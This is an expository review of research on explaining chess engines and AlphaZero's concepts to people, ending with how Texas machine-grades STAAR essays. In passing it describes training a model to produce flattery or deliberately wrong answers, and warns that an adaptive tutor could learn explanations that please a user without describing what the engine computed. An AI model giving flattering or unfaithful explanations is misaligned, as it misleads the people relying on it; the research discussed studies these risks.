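The students had the text in front of them throughout, so the experiment could not show whether they learned anything. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) had already tested whether people learn from simpler explanations. Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts played simple endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help; only the unaided games counted.

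One group practised without help, another saw the best move highlighted, and a third also saw a reason for the move. To produce the reason, a program found the terms in Stockfish's old hand-written formula that contributed most to the move's value, such as the danger to a king, and turned them into a sentence. The fourth group saw these reasons and was also told when a move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate. Das and Chernova had added these further reasons because the formula had no terms for them.

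Neither highlighting the best move nor giving reasons from the formula produced significantly better play than practice alone. The group that also got the added reasons won significantly more games than the group without help or the group with highlighted moves. It did not do significantly better than the group with reasons from the formula alone, so the experiment cannot show that the additions made the difference.

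Das and Chernova distinguish a rationale, which gives a non-expert a sensible reason for a decision, from an account of a system's inner workings. The reasons drawn from the formula came close to being both, since Stockfish did use those terms. But they left out the search, which is how an engine finds the checkmates a beginner needs to know about in an endgame. Only the group whose reasons went beyond the formula clearly improved.

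### False statements in fluent commentary

Modern language models can write about any position without a template, so mistakes like the imaginary pawn on d5 are a general problem. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng et al., 2026) measured how common such mistakes are by asking models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player, sometimes with and sometimes without access to Stockfish and other chess tools.

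The checking system, ACT-Eval, breaks each commentary into small claims, such as that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, that the move attacks the bishop on b4, and that it prepares an invasion along the e-file. The system then looks up where the queen stands, which squares it attacks and whether anything blocks the file. Only the first of these claims is true, because the queen does not attack b4 and a pawn blocks the file. A language model, GPT-5.4, chooses which tool to use for each claim and interprets the result.

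GPT-5.4's own commentary was wrong in 22.0% of the claims that the system could check, and in 9.2% when the model could use chess tools while writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates were lower, at 10.8% without tools and 7.5% with them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more than half of its claims wrong.

Tools made an even bigger difference to whether the commentary identified bad moves. The test included 41 clear mistakes or blunders among 265 moves. With tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones. Without tools, it criticised 39, but the published scores imply that only about 5 of those were bad, so a player without an engine would have no good reason to trust the model's assessment of her move.

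Getting the facts right did not always make the explanation more useful. For 125 of the moves, Hebbar and colleagues had a list of the main ideas in expert commentary. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% of these ideas with or without tools, and the best result for any model was 60.9%. A commentary can lose marks for discussing a sound idea that isn't on the list, so these figures probably understate what the models understood.

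The checker also makes mistakes. Four players rated between 1800 and 2200 reviewed 50 of its verdicts. Each player agreed with at least 83% of the verdicts that a claim was false, but with only 14% to 57% of the verdicts that a claim was true. Of 29 errors on which all four players confidently agreed, the checker missed 21% with chess tools and 48% without them, so the tools help the checker as well as the writer. Because the checker misses errors, the true error rates in the commentary may be higher than the published ones.

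ACT-Eval checks whether commentary is correct about the position, but not whether it describes how an engine chose the move. Commentary could pass every check and still give reasons that played no part in the engine's calculation.

### Reading the engine's internal state

Turning an engine's output into text may lose some knowledge, because a typical summary lists a few moves with their values and leaves out most of what the engine's network has computed about the position. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models with the same training. Both could consult the network of the engine Leela and receive a text summary. One, LLAMIA, also received 32 lists of numbers derived from the network's internal state.

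Twelve players rated 1700 or higher compared commentary from the two models and preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of 180 judgements. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only twelve judges and each gave many answers. The players also rated LLAMIA's commentary 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy. Harini and colleagues call the text-only model's disadvantage a verbalization debt, and it remained when they used a larger language model.

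When Harini and colleagues shuffled the extra numbers, LLAMIA's performance fell towards that of the text-only model, so LLAMIA was using the information in those numbers. But commentary can depend on an engine's internal state without describing it. The judges could say which commentary was more insightful, but they could not compare the commentary with what had happened inside Leela.

QUEEN chooses moves as well as explaining them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built it by connecting a small language model to a Leela network, so that the language model can draw on the network's internal state while it writes. They trained it in three stages:

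- It answered questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check, or what will stand on a given row after a series of moves. A program generated and checked the answers.
- It learned the format of an explanation from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model.
- It improved its explanations by looking ahead. It named three promising moves and explained the positions after each, and another language model merged these into one explanation of the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded the result if Stockfish judged its move illegal or worse than the old one. They trained QUEEN on the rest and repeated the process seven times.

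QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on Lichess's scale, based on 32 games against other engines. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 in the same test, and the median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. QUEEN is therefore very strong but not superhuman, so a user who wants to understand Stockfish gets an explanation from a much weaker player.

QUEEN gives the line of play it expects along with its prose explanation. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8% of these lines contained no mistakes, defined as moves that lower the player's expected result by 10 percentage points or more. Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5 for using chess concepts correctly and not inventing facts. QUEEN received 2.76, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations received 3.61. A model is not an ideal judge of its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN is weak in this area. They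 suspect that false descriptions survive when QUEEN trains on its own merged explanations.

QUEEN might simply copy Leela's preferred move and generate a justification for it afterward. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This makes simple copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose its moves for reasons that do not appear in its explanation. A better test would change a reason in the explanation and check whether the move changes too.

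### Reasons that hold in more than one position

Each plan that o3 wrote for the students applies to a single puzzle, but a player who wants to improve needs ideas she can reuse. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for such ideas with BinProp, a method that compares two moves to find what tends to become true after the better move but not after the weaker one.

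BinProp starts by building a list of motifs, properties that a position either has or lacks. A language model proposes each motif as a short computer program, and BinProp counts how often it holds in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For instance, "The player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if it is at least slightly more common in winning positions and does not largely repeat a stronger one. The language model then receives the result and makes another proposal, for 100 proposals in all.

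Stockfish plays on from the better move and from the weaker alternative, producing two sets of later positions. BinProp selects up to three motifs that separate the two sets well and are generally common in winning positions. A language model then puts these motifs into words to explain the move.

Two sets of positions can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with why a move is good. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true after the better move and false after the weaker one. Press and Golubev therefore test each motif on 24 new positions. Eight follow the better move, eight follow the weaker one, and in the other eight the player starts with the better move but later throws the advantage away. The pawn is still on d6 in this last group, so it cannot be the reason for the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

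When Press and Golubev simply asked the language model Fable 5 for motifs in 100 positions from master games, it scored 3.1% on average. Some of its answers gave little more than the squares the queens stood on. With BinProp it scored 29.6%, the best result of the eight models they tested. That is still below the average of about 35% that would come from deciding by coin toss whether each position has a property. The comparison is a little unfair, since a real property tends to hold in most of a group of similar positions or in hardly any, and one bad group ruins the score. Still, it suggests that a player should treat a BinProp explanation as something to try out rather than as an established rule.

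Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those the same models gave when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts often differ on what makes a good explanation.

Press and Golubev also used their measure to test Cui and colleagues' method, which scored 2.4%. The low score is weak evidence against the method, because a plan for meeting each reply in one puzzle doesn't need to mention anything that applies to other positions. Conversely, an explanation with a high motif score may tell a player that the better move makes her pieces safer, but not what to play next.

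BinProp uses Stockfish to generate and evaluate positions, and explains the differences between them. It does not use the engine's internals, and Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning.

### Asking a follow-up question

A student who did not understand o3's description had nobody to ask. The model wrote it before the puzzle began, and the same text stayed on the screen until the end. If Black played a fourth reply outside the pruned tree, the description might not cover it.

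If the player proposed a move from the worst third of those available, the program that Das and Chernova tested in 2020 gave her a reason not to play it. LLAMIA can investigate a "what if" question by trying a hypothetical move, consulting Leela about the new position and comparing the two positions. It often did this when writing commentary, but it chose the moves itself. QUEEN learned to answer questions about the board, including positions several moves ahead. A program checked the answers it learned from, but its answers to new questions may still be wrong.

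The parts needed for a conversation with checked explanations therefore exist. Suppose the player asks why Black cannot simply defend the queen in the knight-fork puzzle. A program could turn her question into moves, have Stockfish find White's best answer and let a language model explain it. A checker like ACT-Eval could then test each claim before she sees the reply. BinProp already does a simple version of this check with a script that compares the wording with the board. If the language model cannot produce a text that passes, the player gets a plainer one assembled from recorded facts.

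Such a check suits a tactical question like this one. If she asks instead why her knight will be badly placed in ten moves, no tool can determine whether the explanation is right. Hebbar and colleagues exclude such purely strategic claims from their error rates.

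## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A language model that comments on chess uses words and ideas that players already have. If an engine relies on an idea that no player has had, the commentary will either miss it or misdescribe it in familiar terms. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the best chess players in the world.

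AlphaZero suits this search because it became stronger than any human player by learning only from games against itself. Schut and colleagues write H for everything people know about chess and M for everything the machine "knows". They are interested in M−H, the knowledge the machine has and people lack. Their best-known example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The move turned out to be exceptionally strong, but one strong move isn't enough to work out the general idea behind it.

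Winning doesn't prove that M−H, the knowledge machines have and people lack, contains anything a person could learn. An engine might win purely by calculating more than any human can. It might also combine familiar ideas in a new way, or use ideas that people don't have. Schut and colleagues count both new combinations and new ideas as superhuman knowledge.

### The human concepts came first

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for concepts that players and engine programmers had already defined, such as king safety or a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). No one had yet looked for unknown concepts in AlphaZero. Its neural network turns a position into long lists of numbers, called activations, with one list for each layer of the network. For each concept, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the activations to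 predict the concept's value, a method called probing. If the prediction works better from the activations than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something related to the concept.

Many human concepts passed this test. McGrath and colleagues repeated it for each layer and at many points in training, which showed what the network had learned, when, and in which layers. A second training run followed much the same course. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's overall evaluation of a position from human concepts. Early in training the count of pieces mattered most, while king safety and mobility became important only later. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version, concludes that other self-taught systems may also contain concepts people can understand, including new ones.

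But probing only finds correlations. A network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. The match was also incomplete, and in some positions the probes predicted a concept badly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may represent concepts that people don't have, represent the same concepts in a form the probes can't read, or leave out details that are no longer needed.

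A probe can't settle which, because researchers have to define a concept before they can probe for it. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a method that didn't require a definition in advance.

### Comparing the chosen line with a rejected one

To choose which layers to search, they first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied, called the rank. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, which is involved in choosing the move, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The ranks of the raw board positions were nearly the same (728 against 730).

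Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. The evidence is rather indirect, since a direction need not correspond to a concept. The network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may just make finer distinctions among the kinds of position it has seen most. Still, the ranks give a reason to start with layers 19 and 23.

Schut and colleagues next chose positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves. These differences reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training, which is less likely to be elementary.

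In each position AlphaZero's search explores a tree of possible moves and replies. It ends up with a preferred line, and the tree also contains lines that it examined and rated lower. If two lines have nearly the same rating, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the method ignores that pair. Otherwise it looks for a list of weights, v, that separates the preferred line from the rejected one:

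minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. The product v·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The condition requires this sum to be at least as high in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes v sparse, so it relies on few activations.

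Suppose a layer had only three activations. The preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while the rejected line gives (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 2, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) separate them, because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 2. The concept, whatever it is, would be something the second activation measures. In reality layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and nobody knows in advance what any of them measures. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs something to rule that out, such as a minimum gap between the two totals.)

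A good plan sometimes prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For those cases the method reverses the inequality, so that the concept is weaker in the preferred line. It also compares the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later. Each comparison adds conditions that v has to meet, so v is less likely to reflect noise or a mixture of unrelated ideas.

BinProp, the program that explains moves by comparing what follows from a better move and a weaker one, works similarly, but it can only use properties that a language model has written down. The vector v doesn't depend on a written description, so people can't read it.

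### Which candidates survive

Having thousands of activations makes it easy to find weights that separate two lines of play in one position but mean nothing in any other. Other candidates correspond to ideas that players already know. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove both kinds.

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They then used an earlier stage of AlphaZero's training as a student. The student had to be able to play chess but not yet have learned the concept, so they chose the latest stage that picked the same best move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities towards those of the finished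 network, and tested it on the rest.

To test whether any lesson from a stronger network would help as much, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less than the students that trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched AlphaZero's move about as often as AlphaZero itself had after a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have been good lessons in chess generally as well as in one concept.

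The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test the rest for novelty, Schut and colleagues extracted one set of basic directions from the activations in AlphaZero's games and another from those in human games. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from each set, using the same number of directions, and kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

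A vector counts as "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, even if a human has had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty in chess is partly subjective, since any new idea will resemble known ones such as sacrificing material. They argue that an old idea can still be new in a kind of position where players would not think of using it.

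### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where bishop to e3 is a natural move for White. It develops a piece and helps control the centre, and the grandmaster who saw the puzzle chose it. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

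White and Black have each used an extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black now has a pawn on h6. Black castles, and a few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. A queen is usually counted as 9 points and the two smaller pieces as 6 together, but White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

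Players have long known that provoking a weakness can help, but it is unusual to do so to prepare a queen sacrifice that brings no quick win, after which White goes on developing pieces. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn in front of the white king. The grandmaster missed this too and afterwards called the pawn advance "not natural".

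Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept shared by the two positions involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit a lot of strong chess, and they admit that it is not immediately clear exactly what the positions have in common. They also linked the vector to concepts that people have named, "space" (how much of the board a side controls) and recapturing material. These links give researchers clues about the concept but fall well short of a definition that a player could apply.

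### Four players and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and each concept had four puzzles per phase. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's lines of play.
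3. They solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts, and think more time might have led to deeper insights.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

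The published table lists the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it reports fits 7 of 16. Either way, the gain is one puzzle. Together, the four players solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it.

Every grandmaster improved on positions they had not seen before, so they can't simply have remembered AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so they can't have deliberately saved easier ones for the end. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other by chance.

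Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least 8 of the 10 changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time. That test ignores the size of the changes. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because scores move by whole puzzles and any set of changes that fits the published counts has a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. If the standard error is as low as 0.3, the average gain is still more than twice as large, so it may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

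Even a real gain has several possible causes. The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how much the grandmasters would have improved after studying the same number of ordinary AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison with the student networks but not with the grandmasters. The players may have learned something general from the second phase, such as to distrust the natural move in these puzzles. The researchers call this possibility priming and think it is less likely with elite players, who routinely look for unusual ideas anyway. That seems reasonable, but a player who scores 0 of 12 and then sees 12 surprising solutions has surely learned what kind of answer to expect.

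Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty may also have affected the scores. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger experiment.

The study counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is usually a good standard, although Schut and colleagues note that a human player may also exploit an opponent's limited time or energy, which AlphaZero does not try to do. The study did not test whether the four players remembered the concepts months later or whether the lessons helped them win games.

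Some later accounts are more confident. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says that the four grandmasters successfully learned the concepts, which it calls "alien, but learnable". Been Kim also co-authored the original study. In that study, the players did worse on 2 of the 13 concepts after the lesson, and the design can't show whether they learned the others or just learned to expect strange moves.

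The grandmasters' individual answers are private, and DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, but Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles. Even without access to AlphaZero, another team could give the puzzles to a larger group of strong players and give a second group ordinary AlphaZero positions to study.

### What the grandmasters could not ask

The grandmasters received positions and lines of play, without labels for the concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together, and they had to work out the common idea themselves. Chess coaches often teach in a similar way, giving a student several puzzles on one theme, although a coach can also name the theme and answer questions. Schut and colleagues chose bare examples partly to avoid the risk of a bad explanation. They relied on players this strong to recognise a pattern without an explanation, and say that other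 learners may need a different kind of teaching.

The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts after each phase, but only the researchers received them. AlphaZero did not respond, and the players' notes could not change how it evaluates a position. If a grandmaster thought bishop to e3 was just as good, she could not play it against AlphaZero to see what would happen. Any club player can do that with Stockfish at home. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players do the same with AlphaZero in future. A player could then also test her guess about the concept by changing the position and checking whether the preferred move changes.

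### New words for machine concepts

If two of the grandmasters wanted to discuss the idea behind the bishop move, they would have to describe it from scratch each time. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words, or neologisms, for concepts like this. Chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of explaining the whole pattern, and they developed these words by playing and talking together. A useful word applies to many situations but still conveys something specific about each, and people can combine it with other words.

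A new word might also guard against the common mistake of assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues point out that this label encourages people to assume that the unit measures what they mean by sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that ordinary language can already describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it. Hewitt and colleagues also expect machines' concepts to diverge from human ones once machines pass human performance, rather than converge as machines improve, because a machine that can do what people can't is likely to rely on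 something people haven't understood.

They also concede that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. If someone named the idea behind the bishop move, the grandmasters could talk about it more easily, but they would still need the examples to learn what the name meant. The learner also has to be capable of understanding the idea, which is why Schut and colleagues recruited world champions.

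Hewitt and colleagues tried out the proposal by adding words to a language model, including one for the length of an answer and one for variety among answers. These are human concepts that the model has to learn. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and using it can help people see what kinds of answer the model rates highly.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger set of tests in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and adjusted only that word's numbers. Each training example consisted of a question, the request "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer of the desired kind. After 2,100 examples of single-sentence answers, for example, the new word alone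 made the model answer in a single sentence.

They did this for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusals and deliberately wrong answers. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, but it closed only 36% for long answers.

The model could also describe what a new word meant without having seen a definition. For the word that produced wrong answers, it wrote of "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model might invent such a description, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. They call this plug-in evaluation. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. But for a word that made the model use "like" very often, the description closed only 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself.

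The plug-in test is a better check than asking whether a description sounds right, because it tests what the description does, but it can't show that a person would understand it. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, one of the suggestions was "lack". It seemed a poor fit, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word. "Lack" passes the test but would puzzle most people, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym.

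These experiments taught concepts to models rather than to people. People had defined most of the concepts beforehand, so the researchers could check whether a description was right. Nobody has such a definition for a concept like AlphaZero's. The nearest case in these tests was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable. Gemma learned to follow this word along with related words for short answers and for answers with numbers, whereas giving it a few examples in the request did not work reliably. Even in this case, one machine was learning from another, much as the student networks learned from AlphaZero.

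### A machine that adapts its lesson

A human teacher would notice that a grandmaster keeps choosing the natural developing move and would pick the next example accordingly. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim and other colleagues propose that language models should do something similar. In "agentic interpretability", the model actively helps a person understand it during a conversation. It builds a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The person gradually comes to understand the model better too.

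The model's picture of the user can be as simple as a memory of her saying she didn't know a term. It can also be an explicit record of what she has understood and what still confuses her, which the model updates as they talk.

AlphaZero can't hold a conversation, so a chess version would need a language model connected to an engine. If a grandmaster explained that she put the bishop on e3 to develop it, the program could point out that AlphaZero's bishop ends up there too, but with a black pawn on h6. It could then show her a position where provoking the pawn achieves nothing, so she doesn't learn too broad a rule. A program that adapts to its user could also learn which explanations satisfy her, whether or not they describe what the engine computed, so her satisfaction would be poor evidence that the lesson had worked. A better test is the one the four grandmasters took at the end, with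 new positions and no help, preferably with a comparison group that had studied something else.

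## Machine-graded school essays in Texas and Massachusetts

A student who doubts a machine's grade on his essay can only get someone to read it again. He has no way to test the grade, unlike a chess player who doubts an engine and can play her own move to see what happens. Texas, where a machine grades most of the writing in the state tests, offers a second reading by a person. Schools requested more than 64,000 of these readings in spring 2026.

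Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. Each reading test, from third grade to the tenth-grade English exam, includes two short written answers and an essay. A low score can put a student in remedial classes or delay graduation, and the results largely determine each school's public rating from A to F. In December 2023 the state began using an automated scoring engine for the written answers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the state's estimate that grading everything by hand would require four to five times as many human scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

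### How the engine learns to grade

Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine, explains its methods in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Before the test, Cambium trains a separate model for each question, using students' answers to that question from an earlier trial and the grades people gave those answers. A few days after the test closes, Cambium retrains each model on answers from the test itself and rescores everything. Retraining lets the engine adjust if students write differently when the score counts, or if human readers apply the scoring guide a little differently from one year to the next.

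In 2024 human grades came in slowly, so that second round had to rely on incomplete material. For the tenth-grade essay, Cambium used only 2,515 graded answers, or 6% of the sample set aside for checking. Two human readers had agreed on most of the answers it received, so the engine learned mainly from the clearer cases.

The engine measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and paragraphing, as well as some related to the answer's meaning. The student receives a score but no indication of which features affected it.

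Two human readers each give an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation), and their points add up to a score of at most 10. If they differ by more than one point on either mark, an expert decides that mark and the expert's points count double. The engine imitates this arrangement with two models for each mark, one to predict the first reader's points and one to predict the second's.

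Suppose, to invent an example, that the models give these probabilities for an essay's conventions mark:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the first reader | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Model of the second reader | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The readers' points can add up to 2 in three ways, with a total probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. They add up to 3 with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.33. The engine awards 2 because it is the most likely total. The student sees the 2 but doesn't see that a 3 was almost as likely.

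### Which answers a person reads

The engine scores every answer, and some then go to human readers. In spring 2024 there were 9,690,388 answers in all:

| Why a person read the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The human score replaces the engine's in all of these cases. The human readers don't see the engine's score, which makes any disagreement more informative.

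An answer counts as unusual if, for example, most of its words don't appear in the engine's training material. An essay also counts if the engine's two models give it scores more than a point apart, or if it is very short but scores above the minimum.

Confidence routing uses another model to estimate, from the pattern of the engine's outputs, how likely the engine's score is to match the final human one. A near tie, like the one between 2 and 3 above, should lower the estimate. Cambium ranks the answers by this estimate and sends those below the 10th percentile to people. The total comes to more than 10% because the original model and the retrained one each flag their own least certain answers, and the two groups only partly overlap.

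The routing seems to pick out the right answers. On short answers in the random sample, the engine matched the human score exactly 87.1% of the time, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. On low-confidence answers, the engine's figure dropped to 72.5% and the people's to 78.9%. These answers are harder for both to score, but the engine's agreement falls further, so it makes sense to send them to people. However, the method can't catch mistakes on answers the engine scores with high confidence, and it sends people about a tenth of the answers from each model regardless of how well the engine is doing that year.

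Some answers get a zero without a human reading them. They include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish on the English test, essays of fewer than nine words, and essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the passage or instructions. In 2024, about 10% of all essays got an automatic zero. In third grade, the figure was nearly one in six, including 9.6% of essays that were too short and 5.4% that were copied.

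Most of these zeros are probably right, since eight words can hardly show an organised argument. But a child who quotes the passage heavily could also trigger the copying rule, and the random check would not find the mistake, because Cambium removes these essays before the check. The published agreement figures also exclude these essays.

### How closely the engine agrees with people

The report relies on two measures of agreement. Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can make graders look more reliable than they are when one score is very common. If two graders each give zero to a random 90% of answers and one point to the rest, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything.

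Quadratic weighted kappa, which the opening section introduced, corrects for this:

κ = 1 − D / D₀

Here D is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores, and D₀ is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. On one fourth-grade question worth two points, the engine and the human readers differed on 27.6% of answers. If every difference had been one point, D would be 0.276. The spread of scores on this question makes D₀ about 1.14, so κ would be about 0.76. The report gives 0.74, which implies that a few of the differences were two points. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference because the gap is squared.

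The table compares the engine with human readers on the random sample. The essay figures are averages over eight essays and both marks. They compare one human reader with another, and each of the engine's two models with the reader it imitates.

| | Exact agreement between people | Exact agreement of engine with people | κ between people | κ of engine with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
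| Essays | 66.5% | 66.5% and 70.6% | 0.74 | 0.76 and 0.79 |

Students receive the combined points of two readers. The report has no human benchmark for these combined scores, because Cambium never had two separate pairs of people grade the same essays, but a standard formula gives an estimate. If single readers agree at κ, two pairs should agree at about 2κ/(1 + κ). For ideas in the fourth-grade essay, single readers agreed at 0.73, so pairs should agree at about 0.84. The engine agreed with the pair at 0.87. Across the 16 essay marks, the engine matched or exceeded the estimate in all but one, where it fell short by 0.01. The estimate is probably a little low, since an expert settles the largest disagreements between readers.

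So on essays it can score, the engine matches two human readers about as well as another two would. That is a respectable result, though Cambium was evaluating its own product and had used part of the random sample to train it. It doesn't show that the engine outperforms people, because the standard is still the score people would have given. The figures were much the same for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and white students, for poorer students and for those still learning English. The one exception was a two-point question on which the engine missed the target for boys and English learners.

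Even good agreement leaves many marks open to dispute. The engine and the human readers gave exactly the same combined mark for ideas on only 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade.

### Asking for a second reading

A student in Texas can't appeal a score directly. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a parent or a member of the district's staff may raise a concern, but only the district's testing staff can request a rescore, within a set period. A person then reads the answer again, and the result goes back to the district. According to the agency's *Reporting Events*, each request needs a purchase order number because the district pays $50 unless the score improves.

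The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the agency doesn't allow a score to go down. Students therefore can't lose points by complaining, but the rule also affects what the results can show.

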